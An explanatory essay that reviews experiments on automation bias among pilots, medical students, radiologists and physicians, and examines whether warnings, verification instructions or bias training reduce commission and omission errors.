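# Does knowing about automation bias, or training against it, protect doctors and pilots?

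## What automation bias is and how a reduction is measured

Automation bias is the tendency of people who work with an automated system to rely on its output, or lack of output, instead of seeking and weighing information themselves. Psychologists first described it in aviation, and later researchers found it among doctors. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the ways current AI can weaken people's control over their own decisions. The systems involved are decision aids, which alert, diagnose or recommend while a person decides. Part of that person's job is to catch the aid's mistakes rather than repeat them. An obvious remedy is to tell professionals about the bias or train them against it, but many experiments that seem to test whether this works measure something else.

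Automation bias produces two kinds of error, which the psychologist Linda Skitka defined for cockpit work in *Automation*, a report to NASA from the late 1990s. A commission error means following an aid's wrong advice although other available information contradicts it. For example, a pilot shuts down an engine because a display reports a fire, though the engine's own gauges read normal, or a doctor withholds a safe medicine because the prescribing software raised a false alarm. An omission error means missing a problem because the aid did not signal it. For example, a crew fails to notice that the aircraft has left its assigned altitude because no alert sounded, or a radiologist misses a tumour that the detection software left unmarked. Both definitions assume that the person could have known better, so they exclude a pilot who acts on a false reading with no other instrument to consult.

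Complacency means checking an automated system less than the task requires, and it may go on for years without causing an error. A pilot who stops scanning the instruments once the autopilot is on is complacent even if the flight ends safely. So is a doctor who no longer opens the drug reference because the software usually flags errors. But checking does not guarantee a right decision. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, cite experiments in which some people looked at all the information they needed and still followed the wrong advice.

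Algorithm aversion, the opposite failing, is rejecting a machine's advice even when it is right. For example, a captain might dismiss a genuine terrain warning as another false alarm, or a physician might override a correct alert about a drug interaction. Calibrated reliance means following the aid when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Training that only makes people suspicious of machines will cut commission errors but may leave patients and passengers no safer.

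### Five things called training

"Training" covers at least five different measures. A fallibility warning tells users that the aid can be wrong. A verification instruction tells them that they must check its advice. Skitka remarked that participants in her group's earlier studies had learned that they *could* verify the aid's directives, but nobody had said they *must*. Bias training teaches users about automation bias and the errors it causes. Skitka compared it with the warning and the instruction in a second experiment in the same report. Failure exposure lets users experience real errors of the aid while they practise with it. AI-literacy training is a general course on what AI systems can do, how to use them and how to evaluate their output, and at least one trial has tested physicians who had taken such a course. Bengio and colleagues roughly define AI literacy as competence in using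 AI tools effectively and to good purpose, and they caution that the usefulness of teaching it depends heavily on the task, the users and the setting.

A result for one of these measures does not apply to the others, because they work on different things. A warning changes what users believe about the aid, while bias training is supposed to change what they believe about themselves. A verification instruction requires users to check the aid's output without changing their beliefs. Failure exposure gives people a chance to learn where and how often a particular aid goes wrong, which they cannot learn from a general statement. So practice with a failing aid might still help even if warned doctors go on making commission errors, and evidence that such practice works would not justify a rule that could be met with a printed notice.

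Experimenters often combine the measures without aiming to test any of them. Lyell and colleagues gave medical students both a fallibility warning and a verification instruction. They told the students that the prescribing alerts were "highly accurate, but occasionally have been incorrect" and that they should always double-check against a drug reference. The students had also watched a video in which the alerts worked correctly, which is roughly the opposite of failure exposure.

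### The same events with and without an aid

The simplest way to detect automation bias is to give the same events to people with an aid and people without one. Skitka did this with 80 undergraduates, who worked one at a time at a computer that simulated the monitoring tasks of commercial flight. Each student had to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while also pressing the correct button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone. There were 100 such events over eight trials of just over eight minutes each.

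Half the students had an automated monitoring aid, which announced events and recommended a response. Its recommendation was correct on 88 events. On six others it gave no signal, so a student who waited for one would make an omission error. On the remaining six it recommended a response that the gauges or the map contradicted, so a student who followed it would make a commission error.

| Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without the aid |
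|---|---|---|
| 88 with a correct directive | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 6 that the aid missed | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| 6 with a wrong directive | 2.08 | about 6 (by subtraction) |
| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The aided students did better over all 100 events. But they overlooked an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six events that the aid missed, while the unaided students overlooked 0.18 (3%). Skitka counted any response to one of these events, even a wrong one, as noticing it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 (65%) of the six wrong directives. Only one of them followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six. The study's discussion section gives the aided group's accuracy on the missed events as 65%, but the means give 59%, and only the means add up to the group's total of 88.67.

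The aid therefore led to about eleven more correct responses where it was right and about six fewer where it failed. An organisation that looked only at the average would see an improvement of five points and might conclude that its staff had no problem with automation bias.

The experimenters had told these students that the aid could miss events or give faulty information, and that all the other instruments were always accurate. Every aided student later remembered that the gauges were accurate. Three of the 40 described the aid as fully reliable, though even they estimated that it had failed some of the time. On average, the group estimated the aid's reliability at about 82%, when it was actually 94%, so an exaggerated opinion of its accuracy does not explain why they followed it when the gauges contradicted it.

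The experiment shows that many errors remain after a warning. It cannot show how many errors the warning prevented, if any, because no group used the same aid without the warning. The percentages come from undergraduates earning course credit on an artificial task, with an aid that failed on 12 events in 100, so they do not estimate how often airline pilots err.

### Which comparison answers which question

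Comparing decisions made with wrong advice to those made with no advice measures the harm the aid does when it fails. Comparing them with decisions made with correct advice measures how sensitive people's decisions are to the aid's errors. To learn the effect of training, an experimenter has to compare trained and untrained users who receive the same advice. Authors and readers easily confuse these comparisons, which can produce very different figures.

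The prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues allows two of the comparisons in a single group. The 120 students, all in the last two years of a medical degree, each worked through nine simulated cases. Every case contained one medicine dangerous for the patient. In some cases the software had no alerts, in others it correctly flagged the dangerous medicine, and in the rest it missed that medicine and raised a false alarm about a safe one.

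| Alerts | Dangerous medicine prescribed (omission error) | Safe medicine withheld (commission error) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong | 77.8% | 64.3% |

The students missed the dangerous medicine in 77.8% of cases when the alerts were wrong and in 49.1% when they had no alerts. Only the difference, 28.7 percentage points, is harm from the failing software, so 77.8% is not the rate of automation bias. Comparing wrong alerts with correct ones gives a larger gap, 69.5 points, because correct alerts helped many students who would have missed the danger by themselves. For commission errors, the choice of comparison matters little (56.9 points against 59.0), since students without alerts seldom withheld a safe medicine. In the 8.3% of cases in the middle row, a student overrode a correct alert, which may reflect algorithm aversion or simply a misjudgment.

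The rate at which doctors repeat an AI's mistakes can be misleading without a comparison to unaided doctors. In a 2026 simulation, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors who were shown a wrong AI diagnosis gave that same diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (56.9%). In other consultations, the AI produced a suggestion that the doctors never saw. When that hidden suggestion was wrong, they made the same mistake in 19 of 47 consultations (40.4%). Cases that lead an AI to a wrong diagnosis may well lead doctors to the same one. The difference of about 16 points was not statistically significant, so the study does not establish how much of the error the display caused.

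Some medical studies compare doctors' accuracy when they are given correct advice with their accuracy when the advice is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. The suggestions clearly influenced these radiologists, but the comparison does not show how many of the 12 mammograms they would have misread without a suggestion.

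Neither comparison measures the effect of training. To measure that, a study must train some participants and not others, preferably chosen at random, and then give both groups the same wrong advice. Both groups should also be given correct advice, because if the trained group rejects more of the correct advice as well as more of the wrong advice, the training has made them more suspicious of advice in general.

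### Counting reversed judgments

A different method separates the aid's influence from the person's own mistakes in each case. The experimenter records a person's judgment before showing them any advice, then shows the advice and records the final decision. Automation bias is counted when the person reverses an initially correct judgment after wrong advice. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) call such a reversal a negative consultation in *Stuck on Suggestions*, where they used the method with 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, and two weeks later did so again with an AI's prediction beside each image. An estimate was correct if it and the true value fell on the same side of 25%, a threshold that matters for DNA sequencing.

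The 560 aided estimates included 38 harmful reversals and 29 helpful ones, in which correct advice led an expert to correct a wrong estimate. Rosbach and colleagues report the harmful ones as a bias rate of about 7%. They also observed that the experts were reluctant to accept advice that contradicted their first estimate, whether the advice was right or wrong. Some of the 38 may reflect ordinary inconsistency, because an expert who estimates the same image twice, two weeks apart, may land on the other side of the threshold even without AI advice. The 560 also include every case in which the AI was right or the expert had been wrong from the start. A harmful reversal could not occur in those cases, so including them lowers the rate.

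The measured rate of automation bias can change more than tenfold depending on the denominator. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, first alone and then after seeing an AI's answer with its cited sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%; the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 correct ones. In 17 of those 23 cases, the AI's answer was wrong. Those 17 cases are 2.3% of all 736 decisions, but 35% of the 48 in which the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. The 35% measures how often physicians abandon a correct answer after seeing a wrong one from the AI, and it is the rate that training would have to lower.

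Counting reversals may understate the bias, because a doctor who has already committed to an answer may be harder to sway than one who sees the machine's suggestion first, as doctors often do in practice. Net changes in accuracy are an even cruder measure, because helpful reversals partly offset harmful ones. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, a 2025 study of people interpreting X-ray images, accuracy rose by 13.4 points after correct feedback and fell by 4.8 points after incorrect feedback, but that net fall can conceal a larger number of harmful reversals.

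Chanda and colleagues therefore reported two rates side by side. Physicians who had been wrong adopted correct advice in 64.3% of cases, and physicians who had been right resisted wrong advice in 64.6%. Calibrated reliance would bring both rates close to 100%. The two can move in opposite directions. When physicians judged that at least one cited source supported the AI's answer, adoption of correct advice rose from 34% to 76.9%, while resistance to wrong advice fell from 92% to 34.8%. A course that made physicians doubt every citation might have the opposite effect, so that they switched from right answers to wrong ones less often but left more of their own mistakes uncorrected. Such a course would appear successful in a study that counted only the switches from right to wrong.

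## Why knowing about a bias may not be enough to avoid it

Psychologists explain automation bias in four main ways, which Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey brought together in a 2010 review. People may follow an automated aid because it saves mental effort, because they trust it too much, because they feel it shares the responsibility, or because their attention is on another task. Each explanation leads to a different prediction about what awareness of the bias could change.

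### Four explanations and what they predict

One explanation for automation bias is that following a recommendation takes less work than gathering and weighing the information behind it. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, trace this explanation to the aviation research of Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka. In their view, people use an aid's output as a shortcut and need not believe that it is more accurate than the instruments. If so, a doctor who learns about the bias may resolve to look things up more often, but doing so still takes as long as it did before, and she has to make the effort at every prescription.

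The trust explanation seems to leave more room for awareness to help, since it blames a mistaken belief that correct information might change. However, Dzindolet and colleagues found in 2002 that explaining why an aid might err increased people's trust in it, even when those people had been told that the aid had made twice as many errors as they had. Perhaps an error seems more excusable once it has an explanation. It is also unclear how much belief matters. In one of Skitka's experiments, people who thought computers were better at making decisions were only slightly more likely to make commission errors. The link had been strong in an earlier experiment, where all the relevant data were easy to see. Jovchevski and colleagues report that Skitka's group interpreted this to mean that effort and vigilance matter more than belief when information is hard to obtain.

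Parasuraman and Manzey compared sharing responsibility with automation to social loafing, the tendency to work less hard in a group than alone. A pharmacist may treat the software as a colleague who has already checked the order. Training can remind her that she is responsible, but her employer decides what she is held accountable for. Skitka's group found that people made fewer errors of both kinds when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance, but not when they were accountable only for a tracking task.

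Institutions can also pressure people to follow a machine's recommendations. Jovchevski and colleagues cite NarxCare, a system that American doctors consult when they prescribe controlled drugs. Doctors who depart from its recommendations risk being flagged as overprescribers and may lose their licences. A doctor who defers for that reason may know that the recommendation is wrong. Jovchevski and colleagues do not count this as automation bias, and a course on the bias would not remove the doctor's reason for deferring.

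Parasuraman and Manzey explain complacency mainly by attention. It appears mostly when people have several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete for attention with the automated one. People then shift their attention to the manual tasks, often without deciding to stop checking the automated one. Knowing about the bias can do little to prevent this, because it does not give anyone more attention. A pilot who looks at the engine gauges more often has to look at something else less often. But divided attention cannot be the whole explanation, because a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Jovchevski and colleagues cite, found automation bias in people who had only one task, such as interpreting an electrocardiogram.

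### What a person needs in order to correct a bias

A doctor who has the time and the will to guard against automation bias still has to work out how much the machine has influenced her. Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke analysed this problem in 1994. They called it mental contamination, meaning unconscious or uncontrollable mental processing that leads to an unwanted judgment. *Mental Contamination and the Debiasing Problem* (Wilson, Centerbar and Brekke, 2002) gives the example of a law partner who interviews a young Black attorney, finds him arrogant and argues against hiring him. Afterwards she wonders whether his race influenced her, but she cannot observe how she formed her impression.

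Kenyon and Beaulac (2014), in *Critical Thinking Education and Debiasing*, summarise what Wilson and Brekke thought people need to correct a bias successfully. They must be aware of the unwanted process, be motivated to correct it, know its direction and size, and have enough control and mental resources to adjust their response. Teaching people that a bias exists helps with awareness and perhaps with motivation, but it may do nothing for the other conditions.

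A radiologist who sees the label "benign" on a scan and agrees with it knows that any influence the label had was towards "benign". She can't tell how large the influence was, because she can no longer find out what she would have concluded without the label. She also doesn't know whether it was harmful, since a correct label would have moved her towards the truth. If she lowered her confidence in all the machine's recommendations by a fixed amount, including the correct ones, that would be algorithm aversion.

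Omission errors are even harder to correct. When an aid gives no alert, the radiologist may never form a judgment about the unmarked part of the scan. She then has no judgment to re-examine, and nothing prompts her to consider whether the aid influenced her.

In experiments on other biases, awareness has had unpredictable effects. Wilson and Brekke's review, quoted by Econlib (2010), reports that awareness eliminated the bias in some studies, but that in others people corrected too little, too much or not at all. For example, people who have the idea of kindness in mind usually rate a stranger as kinder than they otherwise would. When they realise that the idea came to mind for an arbitrary reason, they often overcorrect and rate the stranger as less kind than if they had never had the idea in mind.

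### The bias blind spot

People may also accept that a bias is common but deny that it affects them. Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross named this tendency the bias blind spot in 2002. Their participants rated themselves as less subject to various biases than the average American. In one study, people who had just rated themselves better than average insisted that their ratings were accurate and objective, even after reading how a bias toward rating oneself favorably could have affected them.

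Kenyon and Beaulac consider the blind spot perhaps the most important reason why teaching people about biases does so little to reduce them. They point out that it can persist even when people admit they are prone to a bias. A surgeon may agree that she is generally susceptible to automation bias but believe that it isn't affecting her current decision. She then sees no reason to use any technique she has learned for avoiding it.

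Reflection can make a bias worse. Someone who asks whether they are being fair may find new reasons for their existing view, and hold it more firmly because they believe they have examined it. Kenyon and Beaulac also cite Baruch Fischhoff's work on hindsight bias, the tendency to see past events as inevitable. Explaining the bias and asking people to avoid it did not work well, and neither did encouraging them to care about accuracy.

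The most effective technique Kenyon and Beaulac found in the research was to consider how things could have turned out otherwise. But in experiments an assistant usually guides people through it. They saw little reason to expect people to use it regularly, or well, on their own.

### Training that lasted

A year later, two experiments in *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) gave better results. Adults either watched a 30-minute video or played a computer game for about an hour. The video and the game both explained three biases and taught ways to counter them, such as considering alternative explanations. The game also made players commit the biases, showed them how biased their choices had been and gave them practice. The first experiment covered the bias blind spot, confirmation bias (seeking and interpreting evidence to support what one already thinks) and the tendency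 to explain people's behaviour by their character rather than their situation. The second covered three other biases, including anchoring (giving too much weight to the first information one considers).

| Average fall in bias scores | Immediately | After 2 or 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| Game, first experiment | 46% | 35% |
| Video, first experiment | 19% | 20% |
| Game, second experiment | 32% | 24% |
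| Video, second experiment | 26% | 19% |

The improvement also extended to forms of confirmation bias that the game had not taught. The blind spot shrank too, and was still smaller two months later. But the researchers measured the blind spot by asking people how biased they were compared with their peers. A trained person may give a humbler answer and still fail to notice a bias while making a decision.

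Morewedge and colleagues also tested how well people could recognise the biases and tell them apart. People who watched the first video improved their scores from 35 to 69 out of 100, while those who played the first game improved from 36 to 59. The viewers learned more about the biases, but the players' own bias fell more than twice as far. The same thing happened in the second experiment, though the difference in bias was smaller. Learning to recognise a bias is evidently different from learning to avoid it, and practice with personal feedback probably helps more with avoiding it.

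These experiments had no untrained group, so some of the improvement could have come from taking similar tests repeatedly, and participants could see that the tests were about bias. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) dealt with both problems in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*. They trained 290 graduate students against confirmation bias, some before and some after an unannounced business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. Nothing in the case reminded the students of the training. Those already trained were 19% less likely to choose the inferior option, which fitted the hypothesis they started with. According to a summary by the Association for Psychological Science, *Debiasing Your Decisions*, the effect was as strong after 43 days or more as after 11. Course schedules determined who trained first, so the comparison is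 weaker than a randomised trial.

Kenyon and Beaulac are therefore too pessimistic if their claim covers training with practice and feedback. But none of these studies tested automation bias. The students in the business case had to question a hypothesis once, in an exercise that called for careful thought. A hospital doctor may have to question software hundreds of times a week while doing other work, and the software is nearly always right.

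### When not checking is reasonable

Neville Moray, an engineering psychologist, objected that researchers often call people complacent without establishing how much checking the task required. Someone who monitors several instruments should look more often at those that fail more often, and seldom at a highly reliable one. Even a person who divides their attention perfectly will therefore miss some failures, so a missed failure does not prove complacency. To prove it, a researcher has to work out the best rate of checking and show that the person checked less often.

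When errors are rare, catching one can take many hours of checking. Suppose one recommendation in 1,000 is wrong, checking each one takes two minutes, and checking always reveals the error. Catching one error then takes an average of 2,000 minutes, or about 33 hours. If an hour of the user's time costs $100, each error caught costs about $3,300.

Whether checking every suggestion is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does. In these examples, the software is wrong once in 1,000 times and each check costs about $3.30. If the software suggests billing codes and a wrong code costs $200 to correct, checking every suggestion wastes money. If it suggests doses of a dangerous drug and a wrong dose does harm valued at $500,000, each check prevents an expected loss of $500. If the software is wrong once in 100 times instead, catching an error costs only about $330. If checks reveal only half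 of the errors, the cost of catching each one doubles.

Knowing where the aid goes wrong also helps. Suppose that 80% of the errors fall in an identifiable tenth of the cases, such as patients with kidney disease. Checking only those cases takes 200 minutes per 1,000 recommendations and catches 0.8 errors on average, or about one error every four hours. A general warning about automation bias doesn't include this information. A user who receives one may check a few more cases at random, which would still take 33 hours per error caught.

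Moray's objection does not apply to all the errors in the experiments. In Skitka's flight simulation, the aid failed often, and the gauges that contradicted it were on the same screen. Outside the laboratory, the person who saves two minutes by not checking is often not the person who suffers from the error, so a level of checking that suits a busy doctor may be far too low for patients. People who hardly ever check also cannot notice that an aid has become less reliable, for example after a software update.

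### Weak and strong automation bias

The calculation applies to people who do not look at the contrary evidence, a pattern Jovchevski and colleagues call weak automation bias. In what they call strong automation bias, people look at the evidence and follow the machine anyway. A doctor shows the weak form if she accepts a false drug alert without opening the reference, and the strong form if she reads there that the drug is safe but still withholds it because of the alert. Both forms require the evidence to be within practical reach, so a person whose workload leaves no time to consult it shows neither.

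Jovchevski and colleagues regard the medical students in Lyell's prescribing experiment as examples of the weak form, because the students made errors partly by consulting less information. Their examples of the strong form are the 38 harmful reversals by Rosbach's pathologists. But those pathologists may have forgotten their first estimates, so a trust game that Klingbeil and colleagues reported in 2024 is better evidence. Players judged from another player's record whether that person would cooperate, and then decided whether to cooperate themselves. Among those who had judged cooperation very unlikely, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% cooperated when advice labelled as an AI's encouraged them to. The same advice labelled as an expert's had no significant effect.

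Jovchevski and colleagues argue that whether trust in a system is excessive depends on how well the system performs, not on how confident the user is. They are answering the objection that people who are unsure of their own judgment are right to defer to a system with a good record. In their example, a loan officer thinks, without much confidence, that an applicant with an irregular income is creditworthy. He knows that the scoring system learned from data with too few such applicants, but accepts its high-risk rating because it has usually been right. His self-doubt does not justify relying on the system in the kind of case where he knows it is weak. The argument is less convincing when the user does not know where the system is weak. Deferring to a system that is generally more accurate than the user is then a sensible policy, even though it will sometimes replace a right answer with a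 wrong one.

The two forms call for different remedies. Telling people to verify, giving them more time or holding them more accountable may reduce weak automation bias, because these measures get people to look at the evidence. They may do little for someone who has already looked at the evidence but needs to give it more weight. That person cannot tell from general knowledge of automation bias whether the machine or the evidence is right in a particular case. Knowing the aid's specific weaknesses is more useful, but the imaginary loan officer knew them and deferred anyway. Jovchevski and colleagues therefore favour systems that display the evidence against a recommendation, or question the user about it, before the user decides.

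## Experiments with pilots and in simulated flight

### Pilots who knew better

Professional pilots are trained to cross-check instruments, so they are a good test of whether knowledge protects people from automation bias. In 1992 Kathleen Mosier and colleagues gave crews in a flight simulator signs of an engine fire. Some crews had a paper checklist, and others had an electronic one that sensed the state of the aircraft. The electronic checklist wrongly advised them to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Jovchevski and colleagues report that 75% of the pilots who received this advice followed it, while 25% of those with paper made the same error. The study compared checklists, not trained and untrained people, so the 50-point difference measures the harm done by the bad advice. Still, ordinary professional training failed to protect most of the pilots who received that advice.

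In a 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, pilots of highly automated airliners flew simulated trips between Los Angeles and San Francisco. At one point the alerting system, which monitors the engines and displays warnings to the crew, indicated an engine fire. Every pilot shut down the engine, although no other instrument showed any sign of a fire.

These pilots had the relevant knowledge. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), the experimenters had reminded them before the flight that five other indicators of an engine fire were available. In a questionnaire after the flight, the pilots said that the alerting system's message was not enough to diagnose a fire and that, without other signs, it would be safer to leave the engine running.

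The reminder prevented no errors during the false fire alarm, because every pilot made the error after receiving it. This holds regardless of what pilots would have done without a reminder. Skitka's first experiment with students, by contrast, does not show how many errors a reminder prevented. However, the false alarm was only one event, and reminding pilots about other indicators is not the same as instructing them to check those indicators.

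Many of the pilots apparently thought they had checked for other signs of fire. When they described their decision afterwards, 67% remembered at least one, although the simulator had shown none. Mosier and colleagues called this phantom memory. A pilot with such a memory would think she had followed the rule. The other third had no false memory, but they also shut down the engine on a message that pilots in the study considered insufficient.

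The pilots may have formed the false memories during the emergency, when they expected to see signs of fire, or later, when they had to explain themselves. Either way, these memories limit what pilots can learn from their own experience. If an instructor only asks a crew what happened, they may sincerely report that they confirmed the fire. The instructor needs a recording of what the instruments showed to correct them.

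Looking at the right instrument may not be enough to prevent errors. In 2008 Dietrich Manzey and colleagues found that people who followed a faulty aid's wrong advice had spent less time looking at the information that contradicted it than people who did not. Manzey suggested that some people had looked at this information without taking it in. Nadine Sarter and colleagues reported in 2007 that some pilots looked directly at the display showing the autopilot's current mode and still did not grasp that the mode had changed. Requiring pilots to check a second instrument would not necessarily prevent such errors.

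### Deference or caution?

Deference to a machine may not be the only reason the pilots shut down the engine. Shutting down a healthy engine may have seemed safer than ignoring a real fire, which could be catastrophic. Skitka found evidence of such a preference for caution in a study that used written scenarios about a nuclear reactor. In some scenarios, the computer recommended a shutdown and the gauges indicated that none was necessary. In others, the gauges indicated that a shutdown was necessary and the computer recommended against it. The scenarios also gave each source's reliability as either 80% or 90%.

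People tended to follow whichever source pointed to a shutdown. About 68% of choices followed the computer when it recommended shutting down, and about 69% followed the gauges when they indicated a shutdown. These percentages are calculated from Skitka's average scores of 0.36 and -0.38, where each choice counted as +1 if it followed the computer and -1 if it followed the gauges. The preference for a shutdown was stronger when an overheating reactor would endanger people's health.

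If the same preference influenced the pilots, teaching them about automation bias would not remove it, because the preference concerns the risk of doing nothing, not the source of the warning. But this preference for caution does not explain the phantom memories, and it fits poorly with the pilots' own statement that leaving the engine running would have been safer. It also cannot explain why, in the 1992 experiment, the electronic checklist led crews to shut down the wrong engine more often than the paper one did, although both groups faced the same apparent fire.

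### Experience and workload

In the 1998 study, as Jovchevski and colleagues point out, experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones. But when radiologists read mammograms for Dratsch and colleagues, the inexperienced ones did worse than the experienced ones when the advice was wrong.

One possible reason for the difference is that veteran pilots, besides knowing more about the aircraft, have spent thousands of hours with automation that hardly ever failed, and may have learned to rely on it. In a 1993 experiment with simulated flight tasks, Raja Parasuraman and colleagues found more complacency when the automation was consistently reliable than when its reliability varied. Radiologists with years of experience before AI arrived, by contrast, learned to read images without relying on software. This explanation is plausible, but neither the pilot study nor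 the mammography study tested it.

Pilots also deferred to computers when choosing a plan, not just when an alarm sounded. In a 1994 study by Layton, Smith and McCoy, pilots planned flights with a graphical tool. When the computer suggested a route early on, pilots were drawn towards it, even when the suggestion was poor because the tool's model of the situation was incomplete. In a 2015 study by Michael Dorneich and colleagues, airline pilots under high workload tended to choose the plan that the system ranked first, even though information was missing and a better plan was available. The attention and effort explanations predict this behaviour.

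### A direct test of bias training

None of these studies compared pilots who had learned about automation bias with pilots who had not. Skitka made that comparison with students in the second experiment of her NASA report. The 144 students worked on the simulated flight tasks in 48 single-person crews and 48 two-person crews. In the two-person crews, one student flew and pressed the buttons. The other helped monitor the instruments while doing multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

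All the students received the same fallibility warning as in the first experiment, and then one of three kinds of instruction:

- The standard group learned that they could check the aid's directives against the gauges and map.
- The verification group learned that they must check every directive.
- The bias-training group learned that people tend to rely too much on decision aids. The experimenters explained omission and commission errors and how to prevent them, by watching the instruments even when the aid was silent and by checking its directives. This group, too, had to verify every directive.

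For half the crews in each group, the word "Verify" also appeared on the screen with every directive. After a five-minute practice session, each crew flew four simulated flights. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directives.

| Instruction | Wrong directives followed, out of 6 | Share | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.84 | 64% | 1.61 |
| Verification | 3.31 | 55% | 2.12 |
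| Bias training and verification | 2.59 | 43% | 1.72 |

Crews with bias training made about a third fewer commission errors than crews with the standard instruction. The on-screen prompt made no significant difference. None of the measures affected omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000) reported the same pattern. A 1998 conference abstract says that the training reduced omission errors, but the report's data contradict this.

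The evidence is weaker than Skitka's statistics suggest. She reports an F value of 12.80 for the effect of instruction on commission errors, which would make chance a very unlikely explanation. F is the variation between groups divided by the variation within them. If each kind of instruction went to 32 of the 96 crews, the means in the table give a between-group figure of about 12.6, and the standard deviations give a within-group figure of about 3.35. F should then be about 3.8. Chance alone would produce a value at least that large about three times in 100. The other factors in the analysis had no significant effect, so they are unlikely to explain the discrepancy. The reported F may be the between-group figure, entered by mistake.

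The difference between bias training and the standard instruction remains statistically significant after this correction, at 1.25 errors (95% confidence interval roughly 0.4 to 2.1). The difference between bias training and the verification instruction is only 0.72 errors (95% confidence interval roughly -0.2 to 1.7). Skitka reports that this difference was also statistically significant, but the published means and standard deviations do not support that.

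The second comparison isolates knowledge of the bias, because both groups had to verify every directive. Errors fell by 1.25 in total, 0.53 with the verification instruction and another 0.72 with the explanation of the bias. On these numbers, neither reduction is large enough to rule out chance. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the instruction and explanation together helped, but only suggestive evidence that the explanation added anything to the instruction.

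Crews that received bias training still followed 43% of the aid's wrong directives. In the first experiment, students without an aid had responded correctly to almost all the corresponding events, so the training removed only part of the harm the aid caused.

Skitka reports each group's errors when the aid failed, but not how often each group followed correct directives, so some of the apparent benefit may have come from algorithm aversion. The students also flew immediately after hearing the explanation, so the experiment does not show whether the effect would last even a day.

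### Why omission errors did not fall

A wrong directive from the aid can remind a trained person of her training, but she gets no such reminder when the aid misses an event. To catch the event, she has to keep scanning the instruments throughout the flight while also tracking a moving target with a joystick. The bias-training group had learned to do this, but the training did not make the task less demanding.

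Skitka's written scenarios support the idea that people often fail to check other information. When participants saw the aid's recommendation next to what the gauges indicated, along with the reliability of each, they showed no general preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that commission errors in the simulator came mainly from failing to seek out the other information, not from discounting it. If so, training should help to the extent that it makes people look. But people reading a scenario have all the information in front of them and nothing else to do, so the study cannot explain what happens when a pilot looks at a gauge and fails to take in the reading.

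Pairs of students missed about as many events as students working alone, and they followed about as many wrong directives. If one person working alone misses about 31% of events, two people watching independently should both miss only about 10%. The co-pilots may have been too busy with their multiplication problems, or each student may have relied on the other. Both may also have relied on the same aid, in which case its failure to report an event would have misled them both. Crews of two people who know about automation bias therefore cannot count on catching each other's errors.

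### The same question with professional pilots

In a parallel study published in 2001, Mosier, Skitka, Dunbar and McDonnell tested 48 professional pilots in a more realistic simulator. Neither bias training nor prompts to verify had a detectable effect. A crew's performance depended mostly on its performance on a control flight and on how important the event was. Phantom memory appeared again, even though each crew now had two people who could correct each other. Two crews left the engine running after the false fire alarm, and both correctly reported that no other indicator had shown a fire.

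This study was too small to settle whether bias training works, though its result seems to count heavily against the training, since pilots are the people it is meant to protect. According to Skitka's report, the 48 pilots flew only in two-person crews, which made 24 crews. If the three kinds of instruction went to equal numbers of crews, as in the student experiment, each group had only eight crews.

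A comparison of eight crews with eight others would usually miss an effect as large as the one bias training had on students. In the student experiment, the trained and standard groups differed by about three quarters of a standard deviation. If the difference were the same for pilots, a study of this size would have about a 29% chance of finding a statistically significant result. For the smaller gap between bias training and the verification instruction, the chance would be only about 10%.

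The false fire alarm gives a firmer result than the overall comparison. Only two crews left the engine running, so at least six of the eight crews given the bias training must have shut it down or otherwise put it out of use. The training can therefore have protected at most two of those eight crews on the event where knowledge should have mattered most.

Pilots may also have less to gain from a short explanation than students, because they already know that instruments can disagree and that they should cross-check. Students who have just met the aid may not know how often people over-rely on such systems or what the errors look like. Alternatively, the effect may be smaller in pilots because a few minutes of instruction is too little to change habits built up over years. If pilots already have the knowledge, more explanation will not help, but if their habits are the problem, longer practice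 might.

### Preventing the bias and reducing it

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. In aviation, the direct evidence for this comes largely from the student experiment and the pilot study. Both studies support the conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate". Students who had learned about the bias still followed more than two wrong directives out of six, and nearly all the professional crews acted on the false fire alarm.

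The conclusion does not rule out an effect from training. The student experiment found that training reduced commission errors by about a third. The pilot study found no reduction, but it could easily have missed one of that size. Skitka called the student results preliminary and encouraging. She told Aviation Today that there were no quick and easy answers, but that pointing out potential errors during training was the most immediate step available.

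A short explanation of automation bias takes little time, so it may be worth giving to pilots even if it prevents only a third of commission errors, provided it does not also make them reject genuine warnings. But if an aid gave 100 wrong directives to crews who behaved like the students, they would follow about 64 with the standard instruction and about 43 with bias training. An airline that relied on the training alone would still have those 43 errors, along with all the omission errors.

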